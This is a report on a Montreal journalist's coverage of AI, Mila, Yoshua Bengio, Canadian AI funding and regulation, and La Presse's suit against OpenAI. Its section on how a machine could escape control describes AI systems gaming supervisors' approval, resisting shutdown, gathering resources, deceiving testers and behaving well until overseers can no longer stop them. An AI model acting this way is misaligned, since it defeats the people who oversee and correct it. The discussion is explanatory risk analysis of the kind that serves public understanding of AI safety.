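# Karim Benessaieh's reporting on artificial intelligence for La Presse

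## Who is Karim Benessaieh, and how has he covered Mila and Montreal's AI sector?

Karim Benessaieh covers science and technology for La Presse, a French-language daily in Montreal. Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is based in the city, as is its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause harm on a very large scale. Much of the international debate about AI is therefore local news for a Montreal reporter. A photograph published with Van Dyk's *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (2026) shows Bengio at a press conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026, beside Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Solomon's German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger.

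La Presse is a non-profit that now publishes only digitally. Its newsroom is the largest French-language one in Canada, according to a biography of its deputy publisher, François Cardinal, on the site of the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association. La Presse Canadienne, a wire agency whose stories run in many Quebec outlets, is a separate newsroom, though the similar names make it easy to credit one with the other's work.

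No biography of Benessaieh or record of his employment dates was found, and none of his articles on Montreal's AI sector was available in full. The evidence is five entries in the bibliography of an academic study, dated from October 2017 to March 2022, which give only headlines, dates and newspaper sections. They show that he was writing for La Presse by October 2017. He may also have covered the sale of the start-up Element AI, the changes of leadership at Mila or the ALL IN conference, but the available evidence does not show whether he did.

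### Mila and the money around it

Bengio founded Mila in 1993. According to its website, Mila has more than 1,400 specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Its members include more than 140 professors from the Université de Montréal, McGill University, Polytechnique Montréal, the business school HEC Montréal and universities elsewhere in Quebec. In November 2025, Mila's scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, told a conference on AI and the press that journalists should treat AI like an intern, supervising its work and fact-checking it thoroughly (World Press Freedom Canada, 2025).

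Much of the money behind Canadian AI research is public. *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), a study by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues that lists Benessaieh's articles, covers both this funding and how newspapers treated it. It puts the federal government's investment in AI at more than $1.5 billion. That figure is for the whole country, and Mila's share is smaller. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which Ottawa launched in 2017, pays for research and encourages companies to turn it into products. Governments also set up organisations such as Scale AI and Forum IA Québec to persuade local firms to adopt deep learning, a technique Bengio helped pioneer that trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data.

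Academics sit on the planning committees and granting bodies that direct public money towards AI research, and some also divide their time between a publicly funded laboratory and one at Google or Facebook. This makes a reporter's job harder, because the scientist best able to explain a new result may also depend on the funding programme that the result helps to justify. Dandurand and colleagues don't accuse these experts of bad faith, but they criticise newspapers for relying heavily on them, seldom going to critics, and paying little attention to the unusual scale of the government funding.

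Element AI started in Montreal in 2016, with Bengio among its co-founders, and raised more than US$250 million from investors including Intel, Microsoft and Tencent, according to The Logic's *ServiceNow acquires Montreal tech flagship Element AI*. The Caisse, which manages Quebec's public pension money, invested in 2019. On 30 November 2020 the Californian software company ServiceNow (2020) announced that it would buy Element AI, open an "AI Innovation Hub" in Canada and take on Bengio as a technical adviser.

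The announcement was optimistic about talent, but The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that about half of the Montreal jobs could be cut. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *ServiceNow looks to Canada as market for AI deals heats up* that the deal was eventually valued at US$228 million, less than the company had raised. The sale gave reporters a concrete case in which to compare forecasts with results, but its price doesn't settle whether the public investment in Montreal's AI sector was a mistake, because researchers can stay in a city after a company changes hands.

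### Five articles, 2017 to 2022

The five entries under Benessaieh's name are these:

| Date | Headline | In English | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2017 | *Google confronte Amazon et Apple* | Google takes on Amazon and Apple | Business |
| 11 June 2018 | *Fintech: Un nouveau fonds montréalais de 75 millions* | Fintech: a new 75-million Montreal fund | Economy |
| 22 May 2021 | *La voiture autonome a-t-elle heurté un mur?* | Has the self-driving car hit a wall? | Business |
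| 1 November 2021 | *Intelligence artificielle: Passer au concret grâce à une norme ISO* | AI: getting practical thanks to an ISO standard | Tech |
| 9 March 2022 | *Intelligence artificielle: Le Québec se classe 7e au monde* | AI: Quebec ranks 7th in the world | Tech |

Neither Mila nor Bengio appears in any of the headlines. Only two mention AI by name, and a third concerns one of its applications. The list is a poor measure of how much Benessaieh wrote about AI, since Dandurand and colleagues compiled it to support an argument about the Canadian press, not to catalogue his work. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be his.

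Even with those cautions, the range of subjects is of some interest. The 2017 article covers competition among large American companies, a routine subject for a technology desk. Two years earlier, La Presse had run an article by Jean-François Codère with a similar headline about Google and its rivals. The 2018 article covers a new Montreal fund for fintech (technology for financial services). Its headline gives the fund's size and city but not its investors, so it is weak evidence about public money.

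The headline on Benessaieh's May 2021 article about self-driving cars is more sceptical, raising the question of whether progress had stopped. In January 2017, another Montreal daily, Le Devoir, had run an article by Florence Sara G. Ferraris under a headline that presented the same technology as a revolution that could save lives. Dandurand and colleagues later urged journalists to separate what AI had already achieved from what its promoters expected of it, and a headline like the one on Benessaieh's article at least makes that comparison possible.

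In November 2021, Benessaieh covered a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry. Companies generally adopt these voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. The phrase about getting practical suggests an interest in how a firm might apply general AI principles in its daily work. That problem was unresolved in Canada, where, according to Dandurand and colleagues, researchers' talk of "ethical" and "responsible" AI had cut short a public debate about binding rules. A technical standard could go further than such talk or be another way to postpone legislation, depending on what it requires.

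### Was Quebec really seventh in the world?

Benessaieh's March 2022 article is the easiest to check against other documents because its headline ranks Quebec seventh. *Le développement de l'intelligence artificielle au Québec*, an undated newsletter article, gives the same ranking, places Quebec fifth for research, and attributes both figures to the Global AI Index from Tortoise, a British media company. That index is probably the source of Benessaieh's headline too.

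Even if the number is right, it is hard to interpret. Quebec is a province, so anyone ranking it among countries has to separate its researchers, companies and investment from the rest of Canada's, and the result depends on how they do it. Rankings of this sort also combine different things in one score. A place can be strong in research and weak in turning research into businesses, which was roughly the worry about Montreal after Element AI. The newsletter's evidence for Quebec's strength includes more than 800 AI researchers and students and more than 200 start-ups. The first figure must be either old or narrowly defined, since Mila alone now reports a community of more than 1,400.

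On 23 March 2022, two weeks after Benessaieh's article, La Presse published an opinion piece by Mahdi Khelfaoui disputing the claim, under a headline that dismissed Quebec's status as a world power in AI as wishful thinking. Khelfaoui had some standing to object, because he and Maxime Colleret had written in 2020 about Quebec's policies on nanotechnology and AI and how promises of a technological revolution shape such policies. A month before his piece, Blair Attard-Frost had described Canada's national AI strategy in the Globe and Mail as fragmented and lagging.

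These criticisms don't refute the ranking, because a province can do well compared with other places and still get poor value for its money. The headline doesn't address value for money. That matters more to taxpayers, and they can easily mistake a high rank for evidence of good value.

### AI as a business story

All five of Benessaieh's articles ran in La Presse's business pages. Three are labelled business or economy, and the web addresses of the other two place the Tech section inside the business pages. This placement was common, and Dandurand and colleagues found that nearly 45 percent of the AI coverage in their French-language collection appeared in business pages. They used software to sort Canadian newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 by topic. Across both languages, they counted 2,526 articles on business, the economy and the financing of AI, and 2,010 on its possible applications.

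It is reasonable for a business desk to cover a fund or a company sale, but the researchers object that such desks often lack the means to investigate how AI affects people outside the deal, such as the workers who label its training data or people excluded by automated decisions. In a master's thesis, Blottière (2023) made the related but sharper criticism that technology and business reporters seemed to follow the language of AI's promoters in research, government and industry. Blottière also co-authored the larger study, and the thesis came out of the same project, so the two works count as one line of evidence.

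That evidence concerns the Canadian press as a whole, so it would be unfair to judge an individual reporter by it. Benessaieh's headlines about the new fund and the seventh-place ranking look like the promotional coverage that the researchers describe, but his headline about doubts over self-driving cars does not. The study did find one difference that is directly relevant to a reporter in Montreal. English-language papers gave more space to Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer in Toronto, while French-language papers gave more to Bengio.

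## How has he reported Yoshua Bengio's warnings of catastrophic risk?

No article by Benessaieh about Bengio's warnings has been found for any year. He may well have written some, since a technology reporter in Montreal could hardly have avoided the subject after March 2023. La Presse ran a piece in early 2026 on AI's risks outpacing the solutions, but the copy on a news aggregator has no byline, so it can't be attributed to him. Bengio's warnings are well documented, and other reporters' coverage of them gives some idea of the choices that anyone on this beat faced.

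### La Presse and Bengio before ChatGPT

The press list on Yoshua Bengio's website includes 14 items from La Presse or its tablet edition between February 2017 and July 2020, with headlines and dates but no authors. Only one headline, from October 2017, is plainly a warning. It is about "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Most of the others are cheerful or practical, such as those that present Montreal as a star of AI, report the city's share of new federal money, or describe ways of using AI or mobile phones against COVID-19. On 1 January 2020, La Presse named Bengio its science personality of the year.

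Bengio probably shaped the balance of those headlines as much as the newspaper did. In June 2019, New Scientist headlined an article about his views with advice to worry more about humans than about machines. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio recalls having spoken earlier about AI systems that amplify discrimination and about the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a small, unrepresentative group. He also supported the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI published in 2018. These concerns all involve people who remain in charge of the technology but use it badly or unfairly.

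In 2012, Bengio said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and that people should ask him again in ten years, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024).

Newspapers could treat Bengio's earlier concerns as a matter of "ethics", which was already the main form of criticism in the coverage that Dandurand and colleagues studied. Their sample of 7,244 articles from La Presse and four other publications ends too early to show whether newsrooms noticed that his later warnings were of a different kind.

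### The change of mind and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost exactly ten years after the remark about the mouse. Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to it, according to Time, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life, then learning you had been building a bomb.

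Bengio was already familiar with the idea of a machine escaping control. He knew the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had argued for years that a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. By his own account, Bengio had been interested in the subject for about a decade. His estimate of how much time was left changed the most.

On 29 March 2023, Mila (2023) announced that Bengio and several hundred others were signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mila invited journalists to a question-and-answer session, so any reporter in Montreal could raise objections with Bengio that day.

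Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* says that Bengio signed because AI had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. His claim is about the speed of progress, so GPT-4's many mistakes don't refute it, and accepting it doesn't require believing that GPT-4 itself was about to cause a catastrophe. The laboratories did not carry out the pause that the letter called for.

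Martin Patriquin covered the letter for The Logic, first as news and then as opinion. His same-day brief, *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt* (Patriquin, 2023), quoted the demand and mentioned Elon Musk among the signatories. Musk's name made the letter easier to present as news, but it also encouraged readers to judge the letter by their opinion of Musk.

Patriquin returned to the subject on 17 April in a column, *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*. Its opening describes Bengio as "once again worried about the beast he helped spawn", and its subheading ties the new technology to the forces behind the rise of Google and Facebook. That is a natural angle for a business publication, and Bengio partly shares it, because competing companies have little reason to slow down. But the comparison is limited, because Bengio had begun to worry about systems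 that their owners could not switch off, as Facebook's managers always could with Facebook. "Once again" is fair, given his campaign against autonomous weapons, but it understates the change in his views.

Reporters are drawn to the story of a scientist turning against his own invention, and Bengio tells it in personal terms. He opened a TED talk in April 2025 with a memory of his small son learning to read from lettered blocks (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). Such stories are decent evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, which depends on the argument.

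### How could a machine escape control?

Bengio begins by arguing that if the brain is a physical machine, nothing in principle stops people from building another machine that reasons just as well. A digital one would have some advantages, since thousands of copies could run at once and share what they learned almost immediately. Companies will want to give such systems goals and let them act, because customers will pay more for an assistant that books a trip than for one that only describes it.

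Nobody knows how to give a system exactly the intended goal. Developers reward behaviour they can observe and score, but the score only approximates what they want. If they reward a system whenever its supervisors approve of its work, it might learn to do good work, or it might learn to make work look good while supervisors are checking. Both habits can earn the same score in training but lead to different behaviour later. Bengio was still explaining this kind of problem to general audiences in January 2026, when he spoke about the technology's risks and direction at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His talk prompted the article *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026).

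Whatever goal the system ends up with, it will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run and by gaining money, computing power and access to other machines. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even without malice, consciousness or a built-in survival instinct. If it is also better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and hacking, it could behave well until they can no longer stop it.

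When The Canadian Press (2025) reported on Bengio's new organisation that June, it relayed his view that leading systems already showed signs of self-preservation and deception, but quoted no laboratory result. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". These included deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to detect its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test.

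This evidence supports the middle of the argument, that training produces behaviour nobody wanted. It gives weaker support to the end, where a model escapes human control. Testers caught the models known to have deceived them, and to escape, a model would have to defeat people actively trying to regain control.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In June 2023, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a public series.

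LeCun thinks that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, a history machines don't share. He thinks engineers will choose a machine's goals, build in limits, and improve those limits over time as they did with jet engines, a comparison he often makes. He also argued that the chatbots of the day could not really plan or understand the physical world, so there was plenty of time.

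Bengio can accept the point about evolution, because in his argument the motive to survive comes from having any goal. His main reply is that engineers can't build in limits they don't yet know how to specify, and that some developers won't bother even when they do know. The comparison with jet engines also assumes that people survive the early failures and learn from them.

LeCun's argument from the weakness of existing systems has become less convincing, given the accelerating capabilities that Transformer described in 2026. The disagreement about engineering is harder to settle because it concerns machines that nobody has built. It continued in February 2026, when Daou (2026) wrote about a discussion with both men in *Safety vs Innovation?* and found their divergence more compelling than their agreement.

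A reporter who quotes LeCun against Bengio has included real dissent, but from a narrow circle, because both are computer scientists who won the same prize for the same work. Dandurand and colleagues found that no critical AI researcher had appeared more than 40 times in the Canadian coverage they studied. After 2023, newspapers could publish much more pessimistic articles about AI while relying on the same sources, because Bengio, whom they often quoted, had become more pessimistic himself.

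Other French-speaking experts were available. *Dialogues interdisciplinaires*, an April 2024 publication on the major risks of generative AI, had Bengio as its guest and five other participants, including the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure and the political scientist Hugo Loiseau. Philosophers and political scientists can ask, for instance, who would have the authority to stop a dangerous project, a question that debates about whether machines will want power tend to leave out.

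### LawZero and "Scientist AI"

At the end of the Munk debate, Bengio promised to redirect his research. Snyder (2023) reported in *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI* that Bengio was considering harmless applications in areas like health care and the environment. On 3 June 2025 he launched a more ambitious project, LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to design AI that is safe from the start. He is its president and scientific director. LawZero (2025) promised to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

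Its central proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would build explanations of what it observes and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Unlike an ordinary AI agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal it has been given, a Scientist AI would have no goal in the world. If its explanations disagree, it should report the uncertainty instead of picking the answer that people would most like to hear.

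Such a system could help with research and guard other systems. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes to change the settings on a hospital's computers. The Scientist AI first estimates the probability that the change will cause serious harm. If the estimate is above a limit people have set, the software blocks the change. Removing the Scientist AI's goals is attractive because it then gains nothing from either answer, so it has no reason to lie.

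The guard in Bengio's proposal could be wrong, particularly about a plan devised by an agent more capable than itself. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. And a safe design doesn't restrain a rival company that refuses to use it. The proposal addresses Bengio's concern about AI systems with the wrong goals, but does little about the competition between companies.

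The first-day coverage of LawZero differed in emphasis. The Canadian Press reported that the group wanted to build "non-agentic" AI, partly to oversee agents, and described Bengio's concerns about deception. McIntyre (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, a brief for The Logic, quoted a list of dangers from algorithmic bias to misuse and loss of human control. The list is accurate, but it presents Bengio's old concerns and his new one as the same sort of problem. The headline is also a little misleading, because the plan's distinctive feature is a system that isn't an agent.

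By January 2026 Bengio was more hopeful. He told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*). Within weeks he was warning Transformer's readers against denial. He can believe that a technical solution exists and still doubt that companies will adopt it in time, but a reader who saw only one of the headlines would get the wrong idea of his views.

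According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the organisation at Montreal's ALL IN conference in September 2026. The maximum is about a fifth of the federal AI investment that Dandurand and colleagues reported, although Germany is to share the cost. Later that week, Van Dyk reported new warnings from some of the most prominent people in the field.

LawZero's funding makes it a subject for business reporters as well as science reporters. Bengio's warnings are now part of the case for funding LawZero, which he runs, and that is a reason to ask someone outside the organisation whether Scientist AI is likely to work. He was already making these warnings two years before LawZero existed, so the funding is no reason to doubt his sincerity.

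## How has he reported ChatGPT and the regulation of AI?

By February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Benessaieh was covering generative AI, which produces text or images from patterns learned in large collections of data. *ChatGPT, qu’es-tu?* (Houle, 2023), a research note for Quebec's National Assembly, cites three of his La Presse articles, from February, March and April of that year. Houle's footnotes give their headlines and dates, and her text shows what she took from them. No later article of his on the subject has surfaced, so it is unknown whether or how he covered the federal AI bill or Quebec's privacy law.

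### Bing and the wrong year

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, called it "the next generation of search and browsing", GeekWire reported. Four days later La Presse ran Benessaieh's *Capacités étonnantes, erreurs flagrantes* ("Astonishing abilities, glaring errors"). Houle cited it for an exchange in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022, an error useful to readers because they can recognise it without expertise. The headline reads like the verdict of a product test, but Houle doesn't mention whether Benessaieh typed the questions himself or which experts he consulted.

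A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, based on its training text and the conversation so far. Houle said ChatGPT's information stopped in 2021 and attributed Bing's mistake to a similar gap. That can only be part of the explanation, because Bing could search the web and add the results to the text its model worked from. The model could still produce an answer that fitted its older training data better than it fitted the search results. OpenAI had also used human ratings to improve ChatGPT's answers, which made them more helpful but did not guarantee that they were correct.

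Houle added that a falsehood repeated often enough online could appear in ChatGPT's answers, and that ChatGPT was likely to distort subjects on which little had been written. Quebec culture was one such subject. In March 2023, Cédric Bélanger reported in Le Journal de Québec that ChatGPT had put the singer Charlotte Cardin in the cast of the television drama *Unité 9*.

Microsoft soon lowered its claims. Its Bing team wrote that the chatbot was "not a replacement or substitute for the search engine", which GeekWire called a change in tone. The February 2023 verdict is now outdated. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, who had long agreed with the advice not to use chatbots as search engines, found a newer version of ChatGPT "shockingly good at search".

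Other La Presse reporters covered some of AI's effects on schools and the arts. Katia Gagnon wrote about education in March 2023, when the Montreal college Jean-de-Brébeuf had blocked ChatGPT on its network and an instructor at Université Laval had allowed it in a course. Marissa Groguhé wrote in April about a "fake" song that had gone viral.

Benessaieh's second article, his only known one on Bengio's warnings, appeared on 29 March, the day Mila announced that Bengio was signing the pause letter. The headline was *Musk, Bengio et un millier d’experts demandent une pause de six mois* ("Musk, Bengio and a thousand experts call for a six-month pause"). The headline presents the signatories' case and names the most famous of them first. Its number is higher than the one in Mila's announcement, perhaps because people were still signing, and "experts" is a loose description of the signatories.

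### A committee and $21 million

Two weeks later, on 12 April 2023, Benessaieh covered the Quebec government in *Comité d'expert et subvention de 21 millions* ("Expert committee and 21-million grant"), an article in the economy section. The province had just asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a public body that advises legislators and businesses, to study how to regulate AI responsibly and what would make it acceptable to the public. The grant appears to be the $21 million that Quebec gave Mila.

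Both halves of the headline are government announcements, and their aims are in tension. In its press release on the grant, *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*, the Gouvernement du Québec said the money would support university research on responsible AI, training and recruitment, and also help Mila speed up investment and companies' adoption of AI. According to Mila, the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, joined a roundtable with Bengio and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, on the need to govern AI better. Fitzgibbon saw no conflict, describing responsible development as essential to AI's "acceptability and integration into business".

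The minister discussed the rules with the institute he was funding. Bengio was publicly asking for stricter rules at the time, so it is hard to argue that public money had softened his views. The choice of the Conseil is easier to criticise, because the government created it in 2020 to encourage innovation. Houle pointed out that the Conseil's study would take place outside the legislature, whereas Ottawa had put a bill before Parliament.

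Francis Halin covered the same announcement for Le Journal de Québec, under a headline quoting Fitzgibbon as saying there would "ultimately" be legislation. That was the more important news for anyone wondering whether companies would face binding rules. Benessaieh may well have reported it too, further down in his article.

A week later, 75 people who worked in AI published an open letter in La Presse asking for a law. *Legal framework for artificial intelligence*, an overview by the law firm Langlois, lists company heads as well as researchers among the signatories, so the local industry wasn't united against regulation.

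The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) supported a Quebec law on AI. Its thematic paper on governance favours risk-based rules that apply to the uses of a technology rather than to the technology itself. A program that ranks films for a viewer would then face few duties, while a similar program that ranks job applicants would face many. The Conseil made an exception for generative AI and other very capable systems. A developer who releases a general-purpose chatbot can't list its uses in advance, so rules that apply only to particular uses would require little of the developer. There is no sign that Quebec has since passed such a law.

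### The laws Canada has and the one it dropped

Quebec already had some binding rules. Law 25, passed in 2021, modernised the province's protection of personal information, and its provisions on automated decisions took effect in September 2023. If an online lender's software refuses a loan without human involvement, for example, the lender must tell the applicant that a machine made the decision. If the applicant asks, the lender must also disclose which personal information the software used and the main reasons for the refusal, and let the applicant put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

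Law 25 gives people a way to challenge a decision that affects them, but only when the decision is entirely automated. It doesn't cover a lender whose employee approves the software's recommendation, even if the employee rarely disagrees, or a chatbot that invents a fact about a television series. Lawyers have had to use several sources to understand the law on AI, and the Barreau de Montréal (2024) put Law 25 on a reading list with the consumer protection act and notices about AI from two Quebec courts.

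Since 2019, a federal directive has required departments to assess the risks before they automate decisions such as who qualifies for a social benefit. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, would have extended regulation to private companies. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. Houle explained that those responsible for an AI system would have had to measure and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, and publish information about the system's intended use and their safeguards. Fines could have reached 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

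AIDA left much of the detail to regulations that the government would write later. A witness before a committee of Canada's House of Commons counted 70 references to future regulations in about 20 pages of AIDA's latest version. Companies therefore couldn't work out what compliance would cost, nor could citizens tell what protection the law would provide. Ministers could have updated regulations faster than Parliament can amend a law, which is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months, but legislators would have voted on the law without knowing much of what it would require.

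Even a good federal act would have left gaps because, as Houle noted, Ottawa is responsible for competition and intellectual property, while the provinces govern contracts and consumer protection. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In 2026, Osler's *Trouver le juste équilibre* found that Canada still had no overall framework for regulating AI.

The federal government spent 2026 mainly promoting AI. Its national strategy, released in June, aimed to increase adoption and win public trust, according to L'Écho de Laval's *La stratégie en IA d'Ottawa vise à augmenter l'adoption* (2026). The same outlet reported a warm reception in *Les experts en IA applaudissent la nouvelle stratégie nationale* (2026). In *Q&A*, an interview for the technology site BetaKit, AI minister Evan Solomon told Nichols (2026) that AI was a foundational technology and that Canada needed digital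 services under its own control.

Solomon made a similar case in Montreal on 16 September. Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Ottawa wanted to speed up AI development considerably, provided Canada kept more control over its infrastructure, computing power and data. That condition addresses dependence on foreign companies but has little to do with safety, since a model run from a data centre in Quebec can still deceive its users.

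Solomon had said earlier that month that solutions to AI's dangers exist, according to Le Journal de Joliette's *Des solutions existent pour les dangers posés par l'IA* (2026). The public money promised to LawZero that September is consistent with this view.

### Binding rules or investment?

Supporters of binding rules begin their case with competition between AI companies. A policy group told a House of Commons committee that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to build systems more intelligent than people, while developers couldn't reliably predict what their existing models would do. It also said chatbots had already pushed teenagers to suicide. Such competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep, which is also part of Bengio's argument for strict rules.

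Those who fear lost investment answer that Canada can't stop the race by itself. Most of the leading developers are abroad, and if Canadian law is demanding, they might launch products elsewhere first, or a local start-up might move. Recent changes in Europe give this argument some support. The witness who criticised AIDA also told the committee that the European Union, whose AI Act took effect in August 2024, had begun to relax deadlines and reduce the burden on technology companies. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

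One reply is that the rules need hardly affect most companies. AIGS Canada, a civil-society group concerned with AI governance and safety, proposed in a brief to Parliament that AIDA exempt moderate- and low-risk systems, such as Netflix recommendations, by default. The group said this would avoid paperwork for most Canadian AI systems. Its proposal would have kept the bill's requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or how a court treats someone.

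That answers the objection about start-ups fairly well, but it does less about the largest foreign developers, whose general-purpose systems worry Bengio most. They would take fines based on worldwide revenue seriously, but they could also respond by withholding products from Canada, a market of about 40 million people. Canadian businesses would then complain that they were falling behind.

Supporters also argue that rules help the market, because people are slow to use something they distrust. Fitzgibbon accepted part of this in 2023, and the 2026 federal strategy paired adoption with trust. The two sides disagree about where trust comes from. A government may build it for a while with publicity, training and research money, but after a serious accident people will ask who was responsible and whether anyone had the power to prevent it. In Canada, the answer would depend heavily on laws written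 for other purposes. The European delays are evidence that detailed rules are hard to apply on time, but this is a better argument for a narrower law than for no law.

### La Presse's own dispute with OpenAI

La Presse uses AI and opposes one of its largest developers. Its newsroom guidelines restrict AI to specific tasks and require openness about its use, according to Thierry Watine, a journalism professor quoted in Université Laval's *Intelligence artificielle et journalisme* (2024). Watine, who had worked with ChatGPT for a year and expected AI to free journalists from repetitive work, praised the guidelines as a first in the profession. Because he is an enthusiast, his approval shows that the rules leave room for the technology but is weaker evidence of how strict they are. Openness also matters commercially. ChatGPT arrived during a crisis of public trust in the press, according to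 El-Housseini's *ChatGPT* (2025), a master's thesis on journalists' perceptions of the system.

On 24 November 2025 La Presse revealed that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. It accuses OpenAI of training models on thousands of La Presse articles without consent or payment. Five other news organisations, including CBC/Radio-Canada, the Globe and Mail and the wire agency La Presse Canadienne, had sued OpenAI in Ontario a year earlier.

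In Isarta's *Their Business Model is Based on the Systematic Plundering of Protected Content* (2025), Patrick Bourbeau, La Presse's vice-president of legal affairs, explained the delay in suing. A claimant has three years to sue in Quebec and two in Ontario, and the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release was less than a week away. He also cited records of visits to the newspaper's site and said robots had ignored its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit.

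Ignoring that file may show that a company knew the owner objected, but it doesn't prove infringement. Training a model requires copying text, which Canadian copyright law reserves to the owner, with exceptions. In 2023, more than two years before La Presse sued, Houle had placed such training on the border between infringing and permitted copying. One exception, fair dealing, covers a list of purposes that includes research, so a judge may have to decide whether building a commercial chatbot counts as research.

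When the Ontario group sued, OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and that fair use and related copyright principles protected the practice. Fair use is an American doctrine, more open-ended than its Canadian equivalent. There is no known reply from OpenAI to La Presse's own claim, and no known ruling on it.

More than 100,000 donors have supported La Presse since 2019, according to the newspaper. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot has less reason to visit its site or donate. Readers should know about this financial interest, but it isn't evidence of bias in Benessaieh's work. His three known articles on generative AI appeared more than two and a half years before the lawsuit. If he or his colleagues have written about OpenAI since November 2025, disclosing the case in those articles would let readers judge for themselves.
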